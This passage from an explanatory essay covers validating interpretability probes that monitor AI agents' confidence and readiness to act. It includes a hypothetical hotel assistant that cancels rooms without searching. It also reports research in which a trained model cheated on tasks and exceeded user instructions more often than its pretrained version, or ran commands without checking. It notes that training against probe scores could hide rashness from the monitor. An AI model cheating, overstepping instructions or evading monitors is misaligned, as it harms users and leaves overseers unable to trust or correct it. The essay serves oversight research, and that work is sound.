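An inspector can also use these readings to find out what training has changed. On the factual questions in AA-Omniscience, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower but within the margin of error, so the two increases must have been about equal. If the two models' answers were otherwise the same, Mythos 5.1 was right on about half of the extra questions it attempted.

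The change Anthropic reports could come from higher confidence or a lower threshold for answering. Suppose a new version of the hotel assistant similarly cancels more rooms without searching first. The table shows two ways this could happen over 1,000 requests.

| | Requests at confidence 0.7 | Share cancelled | Requests at confidence 0.9 | Share cancelled | Total cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
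| Old version | 500 | 10% | 500 | 60% | 350 |
| New version, if confidence rose | 250 | 10% | 750 | 60% | 475 |
| New version, if the threshold fell | 500 | 25% | 500 | 70% | 475 |

If confidence rose, the developer should check whether accuracy rose too, in which case the extra cancellations may be fine. If the threshold fell, training may have rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, and better information about hotel rooms wouldn't reverse that.

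The comparison requires measuring the model's own confidence when it has no option to abstain. An evidence probe fitted to outcomes can't replace this measurement. If training made a model more confident but no more accurate, a probe fitted to the new model's outcomes would give the same readings as before, while the model would act more often at each reading. The inspector would wrongly conclude that the threshold had fallen.

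Anthropic tried to trace changes in behaviour between the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview. The researchers took transcripts in which the final version had misbehaved, cut them off before the misbehaviour, and had both versions continue them. The final version cheated on tasks and exceeded the user's instructions more often than the pretrained one, but took destructive actions modestly less often. Because the transcripts were selected for the final version's misbehaviour, the comparison probably overstates how often it misbehaves relative to the pretrained version.

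The researchers found it hard to attribute these changes to particular features, and in some cases learned more by searching the training data for phrases typical of the behaviour. Many features affected behaviour differently at different stages of training, so a feature could be equally active in two versions but mean something different in each. An inspector should therefore train new probes and repeat the steering tests for every version before comparing them.

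### A sequence of tests for a new probe

Before relying on a probe, an inspector could put it through these tests, roughly in order of cost:

1. **Matched cases.** Collect pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, as Liu and colleagues did. For the assistant, a search result might list three free rooms or none. Record both what the agent should do and what it does, since a probe can predict one without the other.
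2. **Held-out tasks.** Test the probe on whole tasks that it hasn't seen, because steps from the same task resemble each other. *EVOKE* (2026) probes agents in text-based games, with 120 games for training, another 36 for choosing the layer and settings, and 134 for testing. The test tasks should also vary in kind. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one direction for detecting whether a model recognises a test had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark and was worse than chance on another.
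3. **Cheaper methods.** Ask the model how sure it is, calculate its log-probability confidence, and train a classifier on the text alone. The probe is worth having only if it improves on these or costs less.
4. **Random controls.** Compare steering with random vectors of the same length. Anthropic used a related control, the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. For the probe itself, *EVOKE* uses random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise, and a model with random weights to check whether the signal depends on training.
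5. **Intervention.** Steer along each direction and measure the other two readings as well as the action. Pushing the evidence reading up should make the agent readier to act. Pushing readiness up should leave the evidence reading alone. Repeat this with low and high stakes.
6. **Consequential actions.** Run the agent in a realistic copy of the system it will use, with actions such as payments and deletions, and set the cut-off using a realistic share of unwarranted steps.

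Success on questions doesn't guarantee success on actions, as another of Anthropic's tests illustrates. The researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 for the exact command to run a program it hadn't seen in training. Without tools, it said every time that it didn't know. When it had tools and the user supplied a subtly wrong example from a colleague, it was more likely than Claude Opus 4.8 to run the command without checking and correct it afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. A probe validated only on the test without tools would have had no examples of the riskier behaviour.

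### Topics, long reasoning and training on the probe

A probe may respond to the topic of a conversation rather than to the agent's state. Anthropic met this problem when it monitored features during the training of Mythos Preview. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activity was in the top 1%, then had to remove groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the feature's concept.

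Matched cases remove much of this problem, and comparisons with text show how much remains. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether activations just before an agent's action predict that it will soon need to compress or recall part of its history. It compares these predictions with ones based on the surface text and other observable information about the run, and claims only that the activations predict the need, not that they cause it. Text alone can also predict well. In one comparison in *EVOKE*, the words of the action alone gave a balanced accuracy of 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

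A signal that is clear at the start of long reasoning may be hard to find later. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, the accuracy of the tool-call predictions dropped significantly during the reasoning. The probes for recognising a test worked best just before the reasoning began, when the strongest had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Later, scores fell close to chance on two benchmarks, though on another some probes still reached about 0.70 at the end.

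The model's decision may have changed, or the model may represent the same decision along a different direction once it starts reasoning. Training a separate probe at each point would help distinguish these. If the new probes predict the final action well throughout, the decision was present all along and the old probe had stopped detecting it. Reasoning probably does change some decisions, since Anthropic found that deliberation made destructive actions less likely. In either case, an inspector should take a new reading just before the harness runs the command rather than rely on one from before the reasoning.

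The most serious objection is that if a developer rewards an agent for a low rashness score, the agent may become less rash or may stay equally rash in a way the probe no longer detects, and the score falls either way. Anthropic avoids using probe scores as a direct training signal, and took the same precaution with features in Mythos Preview. But it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed. This puts much weaker pressure on the probes than a reward would, though a developer who kept adjusting the training until the probes stopped flagging problems could end up with the same problem.

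Avoiding direct training on the scores is sensible, but it doesn't show how much of that training a probe could withstand. To check whether a probe still works, an inspector could hold out a set of labelled steps from all other training, run each new version of the agent on them, and train a new probe on part of the set. If the new probe separates warranted from unwarranted steps on the remainder much better than the old one, the signal has moved. If both do badly while the agent still makes unwarranted commitments, the signal may no longer be in a form a linear probe can read.
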